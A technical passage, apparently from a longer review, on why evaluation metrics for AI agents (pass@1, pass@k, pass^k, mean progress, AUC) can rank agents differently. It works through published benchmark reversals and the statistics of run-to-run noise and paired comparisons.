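G leads H on both pass@5 and pass^5 but trails it on pass@1. G does better on its weakest and strongest tasks, which count most toward pass@5 and pass^5, while H does better on the tasks in between. An evaluator who reports only pass@5 and pass^5 could therefore miss that H succeeds more often.

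Agarwal and colleagues plotted curves showing the share of runs that reach each game score, on a scale where 1 is the level of an average human. They found that on benchmarks with many tasks, the curves for different programs usually cross. For example, IQN seemed better than Rainbow at scores of 2 and above, and worse below that. Across 55 Atari games, the programs' order depended on whether they used the median score or the mean of the middle half of scores.

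However, crossing curves do not always reverse a ranking. Hariri and colleagues ranked 20 reasoning models on four mathematics contests, with 80 attempts per question. On the hardest contest, the rankings by mean accuracy and pass@2 had a Kendall correlation of 0.937, so they ordered only about 6 of the 190 pairs of models differently. Since k = 2 leaves little room for reversals, this result doesn't show how often they would happen with k = 8 or 20.

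### Why full agreement does not rule out crossing curves

The rule does not work in reverse. One agent can lead on pass@1, and on pass@k and pass^k for every k, even though the two curves cross. *Beyond Pass@k* shows this for pass@k by comparing an agent like A with one that always solves half the tasks. A is never behind on pass@k, although its curve is lower above τ = 0.5. Pass^k exposes that crossing, because it puts the other agent ahead. Agents E and F show that a crossing can escape all three metrics:

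| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.21 |
| F | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.14 |

E stays ahead of F on all three metrics at every k. But if a user needs an agent that succeeds at least 60% of the time, F qualifies on two tasks and E on only one. F has the advantage only for required success rates from 50% to 60%, and every metric gives more weight to E's advantages above and below that range.

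A weaker condition than "nowhere below" covers cases like this. If one agent has at least as much area under its coverage curve from 0 to τ as the other, for every τ, it leads on pass@1 and on pass@k for every k. Economists call this second-order stochastic dominance and use it to compare gambles, because anyone averse to risk prefers the dominant one. The matching condition for pass@1 and pass^k compares the areas from τ to 1 instead. E meets both conditions.

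*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) ranks models by second-order dominance to guard against outputs with very low scores, such as toxic ones. Applied to p, the same risk aversion means preferring an agent that has some chance of solving every task, which pass@k rewards. Pass^k, usually described as the reliability metric, instead gives a higher score to an agent that always solves half its tasks and never solves the others than to one that solves every task half the time.

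A coverage curve also does not show which tasks an agent solves. If one agent always solves only the first ten tasks of a benchmark and another always solves only the last ten, their curves are identical, but a user who mostly brings tasks like the last ten should choose the second. In the comparison by Milletarì and Kundu, the trained model's average success rate on 104 banking tasks rose from 48% to 62%. Its observed rate rose on 69 tasks but fell on 28. Some of those falls must be noise, but the coverage curve would not show the real ones either.

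### What remains when k is very large

As k grows, nearly all the weight of pass@k moves to thresholds just above 0. In the limit, pass@k is the share of tasks the agent has any chance of solving, so a task with success probability p = 0.001 counts as much as one with p = 1. Pass^k approaches the share of tasks on which the agent never fails.

Dragoi and colleagues argue that this makes pass@k misleading when the answers are easy to guess. One of their sets of probability problems had only 30 different answers. A program that guessed among them at random would have a p of 1/30 on every problem, which gives a pass@1 of 3% and a pass@100 of 97%. The model they tested solved every problem at least once in 8,192 attempts per problem. Guessing is a smaller concern for an agent that has to leave a database in exactly the right state, but an error in the grader would have a similar effect.

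*Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends a k between 2 and 32 for this reason. That range suits the mathematics models it studies, but the point at which pass@k stops distinguishing agents depends on how hard the tasks are. In *El Agente Gráfico* (2026), which tests agents on scientific calculations, the agents built on gpt-4.1 and gpt-5 had pass@3 scores of 0.99 and 1.00, and both had a pass@10 of 1.00. Their pass^10 scores were 0.11 and 0.53.

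The pass threshold also affects some metrics more than others. The figures above count a run as successful if its numerical and interpretation scores were both at least 0.90. When *El Agente Gráfico* required a perfect numerical score, gpt-5's pass^3 fell from 0.83 to 0.54, while its pass@3 fell only from 1.00 to 0.99.

### Progress can reverse a ranking on a single task

Partial credit adds another source of disagreement. Under pass/fail grading, p completely describes an agent's results on a task, but two agents with the same average progress score on a task can have very different scores on individual trials.

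Suppose a steady agent always reaches a progress of 0.7. An uneven agent completes the task with probability 0.3 and otherwise stops at 0.4.

| Metric | Steady agent | Uneven agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mean progress | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Best-of-2 progress | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Best-of-8 progress | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Worst-of-8 progress | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| pass@1 with a threshold of 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| pass@1 with a threshold of 1 | 0.00 | 0.30 |

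The steady agent gains nothing from more trials. The uneven agent misses its best result in all eight trials with probability 0.7^8, or 0.06, so its best-of-8 progress is 1 − 0.6 × 0.06, or 0.97. The uneven agent overtakes the steady agent with two trials. It also leads on the strict success rate, although its mean progress is lower.

The reason is the same as before, but it now applies within a task. Let q(x) be the chance that one trial reaches a progress of at least x. Then, for each task:

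- mean progress = ∫ q(x) dx
- best-of-k progress = ∫ [1 − (1 − q(x))^k] dx
- worst-of-k progress = ∫ q(x)^k dx

With x as the pass threshold, these are the formulas for pass@1, pass@k and pass^k. So if one agent's q(x) is at least as high as another's at every level on every task, it scores at least as high on mean, best-of-k and worst-of-k progress, and on all the pass metrics at any threshold. Here, the steady agent is more likely to reach levels from 0.4 to 0.7 and the uneven agent is more likely to reach higher ones, so the metrics can disagree.

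Comparing agents on best-of-k progress, as on pass@k, requires keeping each task's trials together. Suppose one agent always completes half the tasks and makes no progress on the rest, while another completes every task in half its trials and makes no progress in the others. Their run scores have the same mix of zeros and ones, but their best-of-8 scores are 0.50 and nearly 1.00. A curve of individual run scores, as Agarwal and colleagues recommend, is therefore enough to compare agents on mean progress but not on best-of-k progress.

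Researchers who study randomized optimization algorithms have also argued about whether to report the mean or the maximum. Ivkovic, Jakobovic and Golub report that Eiben and Jelasity considered the mean unsuitable and proposed using the best solution found, while Birattari and Dorigo objected that a best result is not reproducible. This objection is strong against the single best result from an unstated number of runs, but weaker against the expected best of k runs when k is stated, because another laboratory can estimate that value again. The expected best is still of little use to someone who will run the algorithm only once.

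It is a mistake to compare one method's maximum score over evaluations with another's score at the end of training. Agarwal and colleagues found that published results put CURL, a method for training game-playing programs, ahead of an older method called DER. The CURL results used the maximum, whereas the usual practice is to report the final score. When Agarwal and colleagues evaluated DER with CURL's procedure, its scores were far above those reported for CURL, and their own comparison strongly favored DER.

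### Time as a further source of disagreement

Two agents can reach the same final progress in every trial and still rank differently on metrics that account for speed. Suppose one agent achieves 80% of its subgoals in turn 1 and the rest in turn 6, while another achieves nothing until turn 5, when it completes the task. With a horizon of 15 turns, the first agent has the higher AUC, 0.94 against 0.75, but the lower progress per turn, 0.17 against 0.20.

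Chong and colleagues found large gaps in AUC between agents with equal final progress. On a task that involved adding a reminder with a date and time, gpt-4.1 and mistral-large reached the same final progress with a non-expert user, but gpt-4.1 had an AUC of 0.50 and mistral-large had an AUC of 0.34.

Chong and colleagues also prove a rule for AUC similar to the one for coverage curves. If one agent's progress is at least as high as another's after every turn, and higher for part of the conversation, its AUC is higher. Its final progress is also at least as high. Final progress and AUC can therefore put two agents in opposite orders only if their progress curves cross, and which agent has the higher AUC then depends on the horizon.

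This rule does not apply to progress per turn (PPT), because extra progress can lower PPT. AUC and PPT must agree only if both agents end with the same progress and one agent's curve is never below the other's, because that agent then reaches the final progress no later than the other.

A final score and an AUC may also rank agents differently because they measure success differently, not because one agent was faster. In *Failure Recovery via Belief Updates and World Modeling for Long-Horizon Agents*, the final score for a stage with several tests is the official reward or the share of tests passed, whichever is higher, while the AUC uses only the share of tests passed. Two agents could therefore rank differently on the two metrics because one earned a higher official reward. To attribute a reversal to speed, an evaluator has to use the same score in both metrics.

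The number of turns allowed can also affect pass/fail rankings. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines PASS@(k,T) as the chance of at least one success in k trials when each trial has an interaction budget of T. It proves that this score never falls as k or T increases, but two agents' scores can rise at different rates. Suppose one agent succeeds in 60% of trials within two turns and gains nothing from further turns, while another succeeds in 20% within two turns and 90% within ten. The first leads at T = 2 and the second at T = 10. The paper also notes that training can let a model solve new problems while lowering its single-trial success rate, at the same budget, on problems it could already solve.

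The table below lists conditions that guarantee agreement between two metrics, with ties allowed. Rows involving PPT compare one trial of each agent.

| Metrics | The same agent leads on both if | They can disagree when |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 and pass@k | its coverage curve has at least as much area from 0 to every τ | one agent always solves a limited set of tasks and the other has some chance on many more |
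| pass@1 and pass^k | its coverage curve has at least as much area from every τ to 1 | one agent has a moderate p on most tasks and the other always solves a smaller set |
| pass@k and pass^k | both area conditions hold, as they do whenever its coverage curve is nowhere lower | one agent sometimes solves almost everything and the other's p is close to 0 or 1 on each task |
| Mean progress and pass@1 | it is at least as likely to reach every level of progress on every task | one agent often stops just short of completing the task |
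| Mean progress and best-of-k progress | it is at least as likely to reach every level of progress on every task | one agent's progress varies widely between trials of the same task |
| Best-of-k progress and pass@k | it is at least as likely to reach every level of progress on every task | one agent gets far on most tasks but rarely finishes |
| Mean progress and mean AUC | its average progress curve is nowhere lower | one agent starts quickly but stops early |
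| AUC and PPT | both agents reach the same final progress and its curve is nowhere lower | one agent achieves most subgoals early but the last one late |
| Final progress and PPT | it makes at least as much progress in no more turns | one agent continues to make slow progress after a fast start |

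## Measured cases in which agents change places

Published evaluations contain many reversals, some due to a single task and others to more than a hundred. When an evaluator runs exactly k trials per task, the size of a reversal is easy to work out, because the gap between two agents on pass@k or pass^k is a whole number of tasks.

### Six models and two kinds of simulated user

Chong and colleagues built agents on six models, four from OpenAI (gpt-4.1, gpt-4o, gpt-4o-mini and gpt-5) and two from Mistral (mistral-nemo and mistral-large). Each agent attempted each of 21 airline tasks from τ²-bench 20 times with the expert user and 20 times with the non-expert. It attempted each of 37 ToolSandbox tasks 8 times with each user. gpt-4.1 played both users, and only the description of the user's manner differed between them. All six models are now old, so the results are useful for studying how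 the metrics behave but not for choosing a model.

Several pairs of agents changed places. These two did so with the expert user:

| Tasks | Agent | Mean progress | Best-of-k progress | MaxAUC@k | pass@k | Completed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox, k = 8 | gpt-4o-mini | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 33 of 37 |
| ToolSandbox, k = 8 | gpt-5 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 35 of 37 |
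| Airline, k = 20 | gpt-4.1 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 17 of 21 |
| Airline, k = 20 | mistral-large | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 18 of 21 |

Mean progress averages the trials and gives partial credit, while pass@k takes the best trial and counts only full completion. Best-of-k progress takes the best trial but keeps partial credit. On ToolSandbox, gpt-5 already leads on best-of-8 progress, so taking the best trial is enough to reverse the order. On the airline tasks, taking the best trial removes gpt-4.1's lead but doesn't put mistral-large ahead, since both score 0.94. Mistral-large leads on pass@20 because its best trials completed the whole task more often.

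Multiplying a gap in mean progress by the number of tasks converts it to an equivalent number of complete tasks, which can be compared with a gap in pass@k. On the airline tasks, gpt-4.1's lead of 0.21 in mean progress is equivalent to 4.4 complete tasks. Mistral-large leads by one task on pass@20 and by the equivalent of less than half a task on MaxAUC. On ToolSandbox, gpt-4o-mini leads by the equivalent of about five tasks on mean progress, and gpt-5 leads by two tasks on pass@8.

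A one-task lead on pass@20 can depend on a single conversation. The gpt-4.1 agent had 420 conversations with the expert airline user and never completed four of the 21 tasks. One success on any of those four would have tied it with mistral-large. The gpt-4.1 agent's lead on mean progress is harder to overturn because it depends on all 420 conversations.

Chong and colleagues also ran five of the models on 25 retail tasks, 20 times each. With the expert user, gpt-4.1 had the highest mean progress, 0.92, but completed only 23 of the tasks at least once. gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini averaged 0.87 and 0.81, and each completed all 25 at least once. With the non-expert user, gpt-4o-mini's mean progress was 0.01 higher than gpt-4o's, but it completed 22 tasks at least once, compared with 24 for gpt-4o. gpt-4o-mini often nearly finished a task without completing it.

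### Easy tasks hide the differences

Chong and colleagues report separate scores for the five "easy" airline tasks, which they define as those completed in each of four independent runs. With the expert user, five of the six agents completed each task at least once in 20 trials, so they share a pass@20 of 1.00. Their mean progress ranged from 0.65 for mistral-large to 0.95 for gpt-4.1.

The sixth agent, gpt-4o-mini, had a mean progress of 0.70, higher than mistral-large's. However, it completed only four of the five tasks at least once, so its pass@20 is 0.80. With only five tasks, one task changes pass@20 by 20 percentage points.

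Best-of-20 progress obscures the differences between agents just as much on the retail tasks. With the expert user, all five agents scored 0.99 or 1.00, including mistral-nemo, whose mean progress was only 0.57. A smaller k would probably have separated the agents better.

### When the user and the grader change too

Chong and colleagues also tested five of the models with τ²-bench's original evaluation method, on the same tasks and with the same number of trials. They found several changes in ranking, which they present as a reason to report AUC and progress per turn. However, the original method uses a different simulated user and different grading, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the metric.

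The pass@20 scores make this clear, because both methods report them. These are the numbers of airline tasks, out of 21, that each agent completed at least once:

| Agent | Original τ²-bench evaluation | Chong and colleagues, expert user | Chong and colleagues, non-expert user |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 16 | 17 | 18 |
| mistral-large | 15 | 18 | 16 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 14 | 13 | 16 |
| mistral-nemo | 9 | 18 | 8 |

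In the original evaluation, gpt-4.1 is one task ahead of mistral-large, but with the expert user it is one task behind. Both comparisons use the same metric, so the choice of metric cannot explain the change in order.

The user matters even more for mistral-nemo, which is five tasks ahead of gpt-4o-mini with the expert user and eight behind with the non-expert user. Those two columns use the same judge and metric, so the difference comes from the user or from chance. An expert isn't better for every agent. Chong and colleagues found conversations in which the expert gave all the information in the first message, which overwhelmed the agent and led it to make things up.

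Human reviewers checked 16 conversations with each kind of simulated user. The expert left out or violated part of its instructions in one conversation, and the non-expert did so in two. An agent may fail such a conversation because of the user's mistake.

The original evaluation contains reversals caused by the metric alone. On the 21 airline tasks, gpt-4o-mini completed more tasks at least once than gpt-4o did (14 against 12), but gpt-4o had the higher pass^4 (0.13 against 0.10) in the same trials. This example is weak because the difference in pass^4 amounts to less than one task.

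### Audit tasks: the same average with and without consistency

*FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on work that junior auditors do. The agent receives the files of an invented company and fills in a workpaper, a spreadsheet in which an auditor records the checks made and the evidence for them. A workpaper has about ten graded items on average, and a trial passes only if the agent gets all of them right. Eleven models attempted 45 of these tasks eight times each, for 3,960 trials in total. All the models used the same simple harness, whose only tool was a command line.

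The numbers in brackets are tasks out of 45:

| Model | pass@1 | Partial credit | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.2% | 95.8% | 0.87 (39) | 0.44 (20) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.8% | 94.8% | 0.82 (37) | 0.31 (14) |
| Grok 4.6 | 47.2% | 91.1% | 0.64 (29) | 0.18 (8) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.2% | 89.4% | 0.64 (29) | 0.18 (8) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 43.6% | 91.0% | 0.76 (34) | 0.13 (6) |
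| GPT-5.6 Terra | 40.3% | 88.7% | 0.64 (29) | 0.07 (3) |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.4% | 89.6% | 0.67 (30) | 0.13 (6) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 33.1% | 88.3% | 0.60 (27) | 0.02 (1) |
| GLM-5.2 | 29.4% | 87.6% | 0.58 (26) | 0.16 (7) |
| Kimi K3 | 28.9% | 86.0% | 0.58 (26) | 0.00 (0) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27.5% | 87.9% | 0.44 (20) | 0.18 (8) |

GPT-6 Astra passed 157 of its 360 trials and Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 99, a difference equal to all the trials for about seven tasks. Gemini still has the higher pass^8, because it passed eight tasks on every trial and Astra passed six. Gemini also failed every trial on 25 tasks, compared with 11 for Astra, so its results are much closer to all or nothing.

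Six of the 45 tasks involve the same type of workpaper, in which the agent checks that a company's list of accounting entries is complete. Both agents got every graded item right on all six in every trial. Astra passed no other task in every trial, but Gemini passed two others every time, and the reversal depends entirely on those two.

The ranking also depends on k. Astra leads on pass^3, 0.22 to 0.20, but Gemini leads on pass^4, 0.19 to 0.18. An evaluator who ran three trials per task, as many do, would have found no reversal.

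GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 provide a stronger example. They passed 106 and 104 trials, and each passed 26 tasks at least once, so their pass@1 scores are nearly equal and their pass@8 scores are equal. But GLM-5.2 passed seven tasks on all eight trials, and those tasks accounted for more than half of its successes. Kimi K3 passed no task on all eight trials, so the gap on pass^8 is seven tasks, compared with two for Astra and Gemini.

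Partial credit changes the order less. It puts Astra ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had passed two more trials, and lifts Gemini from last place to ninth. All eleven partial-credit scores are between 86% and 96%, while pass@1 ranges from 27.5% to 69.2%. Most failed workpapers were therefore mostly right, though an audit firm would still have to find the errors in them.

Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 come first and second in every column of the table, but the order depends on how long each model is allowed to reason. Nearly all the models, including Astra, ran at a "medium" reasoning setting, and GLM-5.2 ran at "high". When Huang and colleagues varied Astra's setting, its pass@1 rose from 23.6% at the lowest level, which would put it last in the table, to 71.1% at the highest, which would put it first. The average cost of a trial rose from $1.32 to $8.27.

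### Business workflows: reversals of more than a hundred tasks

The largest reversals come from *One Success Isn't Reliability*, which tested 18 models on the 507 tasks in Thinkingbox. A simulated user asks for something like a refund, a changed booking or access to an internal application. The agent must follow the company's policies and leave the database in exactly the right state. On 30 of the tasks, the agent's final message must also meet requirements such as keeping information confidential.

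These are the six models with the highest pass@1:

| Model | pass@1 | Solved at least once in 20 | Solved all 20 times | Solved only sometimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 401 | 241 | 160 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 462 | 128 | 334 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.9% | 440 | 82 | 358 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 449 | 102 | 347 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 360 | 231 | 129 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 476 | 68 | 408 |

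Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra had the most tasks solved on every attempt and the fewest solved at least once. Kimi-K3 had the most tasks solved at least once and the fewest solved on every attempt. Among all 18 models, Claude Opus 5 ranked first on pass@1 and ninth on pass@20.

Astra and Kimi-K3 differ by less than one percentage point on pass@1. Kimi-K3 solved 116 more tasks than Astra at least once, but Astra solved 163 more tasks on every attempt. A company that can check each attempt and retry would have good reason to prefer Kimi-K3, while one that lets the agent act unsupervised would prefer Astra.

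The task counts suit this comparison better than the published pass^20 scores, which are 47.53% for Claude Opus 5 and 17.60% for Kimi-K3. The paper's formula is the plug-in estimate, which gives some credit for tasks solved in only some of the runs, so Kimi-K3's score is higher than the 13.41% that its 68 perfect tasks would give. But Claude Opus 5's score is exactly 241 out of 507, with no credit for tasks it solved 18 or 19 times. It is apparently a subset estimate, so the published gap understates the real one.

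Thinkingbox counts server errors as failures, so an agent that lost a random 1% of its trials to such errors would lose about 18% of its perfect records.

The simulated user may also have caused some failures by making up details that its instructions didn't support. Two language models checked for this and flagged 10.4% of the user's messages to GPT-5.4 and 1.7% of those to Claude Opus 5. Human reviewers agreed with only about half of the flags they examined, but if the difference is real, a perfect record was harder for GPT-5.4 to achieve. Made-up details are unlikely to be the main reason the models' results differ, because the rate for Qwen3.8-27B was only 2.0% and that model solved just 38 tasks every time.

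Consistency on one benchmark may not carry over to another. On Thinkingbox, GPT-6 Astra solved 129 of 507 tasks in some trials but not others, the fewest of the six models above. On the audit tasks, it had mixed results on 28 of 45, the most of all eleven models, even though eight trials give an agent fewer chances for mixed results than Thinkingbox's 20. The two evaluations used different harnesses and may have used different reasoning settings, so the cause is unclear, but the Thinkingbox results alone are not enough to call Astra a consistent model.

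Agents' order on pass@1 also depends on the choice of tasks. Claude Opus 5 leads GPT-5.4 in four of Thinkingbox's five business areas, but on travel bookings it succeeded in 50.0% of trials and GPT-5.4 in 68.1%, a difference equivalent to about 19 of the 104 booking tasks.

### Rank inversions on longer tasks

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) reports "rank inversions" between capability and reliability. Both rankings use pass@1, but the capability ranking covers tasks that would take a person up to five minutes, while the reliability ranking covers tasks that would take two hours or more. The inversions therefore show agents changing places between short and long tasks, not between pass@1 and pass^k.

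One study tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, running each task three times in each of two harnesses. The tasks were divided by length into four groups of 99. The ranking changed most clearly between Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B in the simpler harness. Qwen3 led by one task on the shortest group (75.8% to 74.7%), but Llama led by 20 tasks on the longest (54.5% to 34.3%).

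Another of the paper's examples is doubtful. One table puts GLM-4.5 Air first on the shortest tasks, with 94.9%, and fourth on the longest. A second table from the same harness puts it fourth on both, with 91% on the shortest. Every score in the first table is a whole number of tasks out of 99, which suggests that it counts one result per task and the second averages all three trials. If so, the second is more reliable. Between the shortest and longest tasks, 8 of the 45 pairs of models change order in the first table and 4 in the second.

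Khanal and colleagues also measured partial credit, the weighted share of a task's three to six subtasks that an agent completed. Comparing partial credit with pass@1 within each group of tasks isolates the effect of the metric. The two metrics rank the models differently in only 3 of 180 pairwise comparisons. In all three, Llama 3.3 70B earned more partial credit than the other model but completed fewer tasks.

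### How often the order stays the same

Most pairs of agents keep their order when the metric changes. In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents three times on each of 284 tasks, which involved answering questions about a codebase, writing tests and restructuring code. Eight models used the same minimal harness, and only one of their 28 pairs changed order between pass@1 and pass^3. Opus 4.7 led GPT 5.4 on pass@1, 38.9% to 38.0%, but it passed 77 tasks all three times, while GPT 5.4 passed 82.

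Changing the harness affected the same two models' scores. When each ran in its own developer's harness, GPT 5.4 led on pass@1, 43.5% to 41.9%, and the two tied on pass^3 with 83 tasks each.

The table below counts pairs of agents in all five evaluations, using the published scores, with separate counts for each set of tasks, kind of user or harness. A pair is tied if the two agents have the same score on at least one of the metrics.

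| Tasks | Metrics compared | Pairs | Same order | Reversed | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, retail and ToolSandbox | mean progress and pass@k (k = 8 or 20) | 80 | 53 | 17 | 10 |
| Audit | pass@1 and pass^8 | 55 | 40 | 11 | 4 |
| Audit | pass@1 and pass@8 | 55 | 46 | 5 | 4 |
| Audit | pass@1 and partial credit | 55 | 50 | 5 | 0 |
| Thinkingbox | pass@1 and solved all 20 times | 153 | 135 | 12 | 6 |
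| Thinkingbox | pass@1 and pass@20 | 153 | 131 | 22 | 0 |
| Four lengths of task | partial credit and pass@1 | 180 | 171 | 3 | 6 |
| Coding | pass@1 and pass^3 | 43 | 41 | 1 | 1 |

The share of reversed pairs ranges from about 2% to 21%. It is lowest where the two rankings have less room to differ, either because k is only 3 or because both metrics average over trials.

These shares understate how often the metrics disagree about the leading agents, because they include many pairs that no metric could plausibly reverse. For example, the weakest model on Thinkingbox solved only three tasks in any of its runs, so it comes last on both pass@1 and pass@20. Among the six models with the highest pass@1, pass@20 reverses 9 of the 15 pairs.

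A few agents account for most of the reversals. On the audit tasks, 10 of the 11 reversals between pass@1 and pass^8 involve Gemini 3.8 Flash or GLM-5.2. Both agents have low average success rates but pass several tasks every time. On Thinkingbox, 10 of the 12 reversals between pass@1 and the number of tasks solved every time involve GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 4.6.

The Thinkingbox count is slightly uncertain because the paper gives conflicting results for Claude Opus 4.6. Its main table lists a pass@1 of 32.1%, but its chart of failure rates by business area implies about 38%. With the higher figure, the number of reversals would fall from 12 to 9 when agents are ranked by tasks solved every time, and rise from 22 to 25 when they are ranked by pass@20.

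## How to tell a real reversal from noise

Some of these reversals may be due to chance and would disappear if the evaluators ran the same agents again. To judge this, an evaluator needs to know how much each agent's score and the difference between two agents' scores vary between runs.

### How much a score changes from run to run

Bjarnason and colleagues ran three coding models in two harnesses, each at two temperatures, ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. In those 60,000 trials, scores from single runs of the same agent differed by up to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

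Setting the temperature to zero did not make the scores steadier. In the R2E-Gym harness, Qwen3-32B scored between 19.8% and 25.2% at temperature zero, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, compared with 1.4 at its usual temperature. No agent varied less at temperature zero, although ten runs are too few to show that any agent varied more. The lower temperature also reduced DeepSWE-preview's average in a minimal harness called nano-agent from 31.4% to 20.4%, a drop far too large to be noise.

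Bjarnason and colleagues also calculate how many runs each of two agents needs. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference between the agents, the number is:

- runs per agent = 2 × [(1.96 + 0.84) × σ/Δ]²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With σ at 1.5 points, detecting a two-point difference takes 9 runs per agent, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36.

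Small benchmarks are even noisier. In *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, Hariri and colleagues also ranked their 20 models using one trial per question, on contests of 30 questions each. Even the best of their ranking methods had average Kendall correlations of only 0.78 to 0.86 with the ranking by mean accuracy over 80 trials, equivalent to ordering about 13 to 21 of the 190 pairs of models differently.

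Uncertainty about a score is different from inconsistency in the agent. Devstral-2 in nano-agent had a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. More trials would make all three figures more precise but would not bring them closer together.

### These tasks, or tasks like them

A score can support a claim about the tasks in the benchmark or a broader claim about similar tasks. The broader claim is always less certain, and extra trials reduce its uncertainty much less.

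Suppose an agent attempts each of M tasks n times. On a task with success probability p, the observed success rate varies around p with variance p(1 − p)/n. The benchmark score averages M of these rates. If the trials are independent, the variance of an average is the average variance divided by M:

- for these tasks: variance = [average of p(1 − p)/n] / M

For the broader claim, Milletarì and Kundu treat the tasks as a random sample from a larger population. The score then also depends on which tasks happened to be in the sample. By the law of total variance, the observed rate on a randomly chosen task has a variance equal to the variance of p between tasks plus the average variance within a task:

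- for similar tasks: variance = [variance of p between tasks + average of p(1 − p)/n] / M

More trials reduce only the part with n in it, while more tasks reduce both parts.

DeepSWE-preview's average score in R2E-Gym was 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The first formula, with n = 1 and M = 500, gives an average p(1 − p) of 500 × 0.015², or about 0.113. The variance of a single trial on a randomly chosen task is 0.344 × 0.656, or 0.226, so the variance of p between tasks must be the remaining 0.113.

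The standard error of a score is the square root of its variance. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

| Trials per task, on 500 tasks | Standard error for these tasks | Standard error for similar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 points | 2.1 points |
| 5 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 1.5 |

Increasing the number of trials per task from 1 to 100 reduces the first standard error by 90% but the second by less than a third. An evaluator who could run 5,000 trials on 5,000 different tasks would reduce the second to 0.7 points.

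A common mistake is to treat every trial as a new task. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 trials each and got an average of 48.3%. Treating the 400 results as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 points, but the correct standard error for similar tasks was 7.3 points.

The second formula assumes the tasks are a random sample, but people rarely build benchmarks that way. If a benchmark contains many closely related tasks, the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. If it leaves out a kind of task users often bring, running more trials will not correct the score.

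### How uncertainty in pass@k and pass^k depends on the number of successes

Milletarì and Kundu also give exact variances for the subset estimates of pass@k and pass^k. The estimate of pass^k averages over all groups of k trials, so its variance depends on how much those groups overlap. Two groups that share r trials contain 2k − r different trials between them, and all of these succeed with probability p^(2k − r). If w(r) is the chance that two randomly chosen groups share exactly r trials, then for one task:

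- variance of the pass^k estimate = the sum over r of w(r) × [p^(2k − r) − p^(2k)]

Replacing p with 1 − p gives the variance for pass@k. In practice an evaluator has to use the observed success rate in place of p. With n = 8 and k = 4, the estimated standard errors for a single task are:

| Successes in 8 trials | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
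| 4 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pass@4 is most uncertain on tasks the agent rarely solves, and pass^4 is most uncertain on tasks it nearly always solves. One more success or failure on those tasks changes the estimate a lot.

The zeros in the first and last rows are misleading. An agent with p = 0.9 has a 43% chance of solving a task in all eight runs. Its estimated pass^4 is then 1.00 with no apparent error, although the true value is 0.66.

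This problem also affects comparisons. Milletarì and Kundu count the tasks on which further training changed the success rate of Qwen3.8-27B by more than 1.96 estimated standard errors. With 20 trials per version, a fall from 20 successes to 16 would count, because the perfect record adds nothing to the estimated error. Fisher's exact test, which does not rely on estimated errors, gives an 11% chance of a split at least that uneven when nothing has changed. They found 46 such changes among 104 banking tasks, where chance should produce about five, so training clearly affected many tasks. They found only 10 among 98 retail tasks, and several of those could easily be due to chance.

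When n = k, the variance becomes p^k(1 − p^k). For a task with p = 0.75 and k = 4, the standard error is 0.47 with four trials and 0.29 with eight. Averaging two separate four-trial evaluations would give a higher standard error than the eight-trial estimate, 0.33, because it uses only two of the 70 possible groups of four.

### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

In a reversal, one agent leads on one metric and the other leads on a second. An evaluator needs evidence for both leads, and separate error bars around each agent's scores are a poor way to judge either.

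On Thinkingbox's retail tasks, Milletarì and Kundu report a pass@1 of 64.0% before training and 67.9% after it, with standard errors of 4.1 and 4.2 points. The error bars overlap almost completely. But most of that uncertainty is about which tasks are in the benchmark, and both versions of the model attempted the same ones. A paired comparison first takes the difference between the two versions on each task, so a task that is hard for both no longer adds noise. For a claim about similar tasks:

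- variance of the difference = [variance between tasks of (pA − pB) + average within-task variance for A + average within-task variance for B] / M

Here pA and pB are the two agents' success probabilities on the same task, and each within-task variance is p(1 − p)/n.

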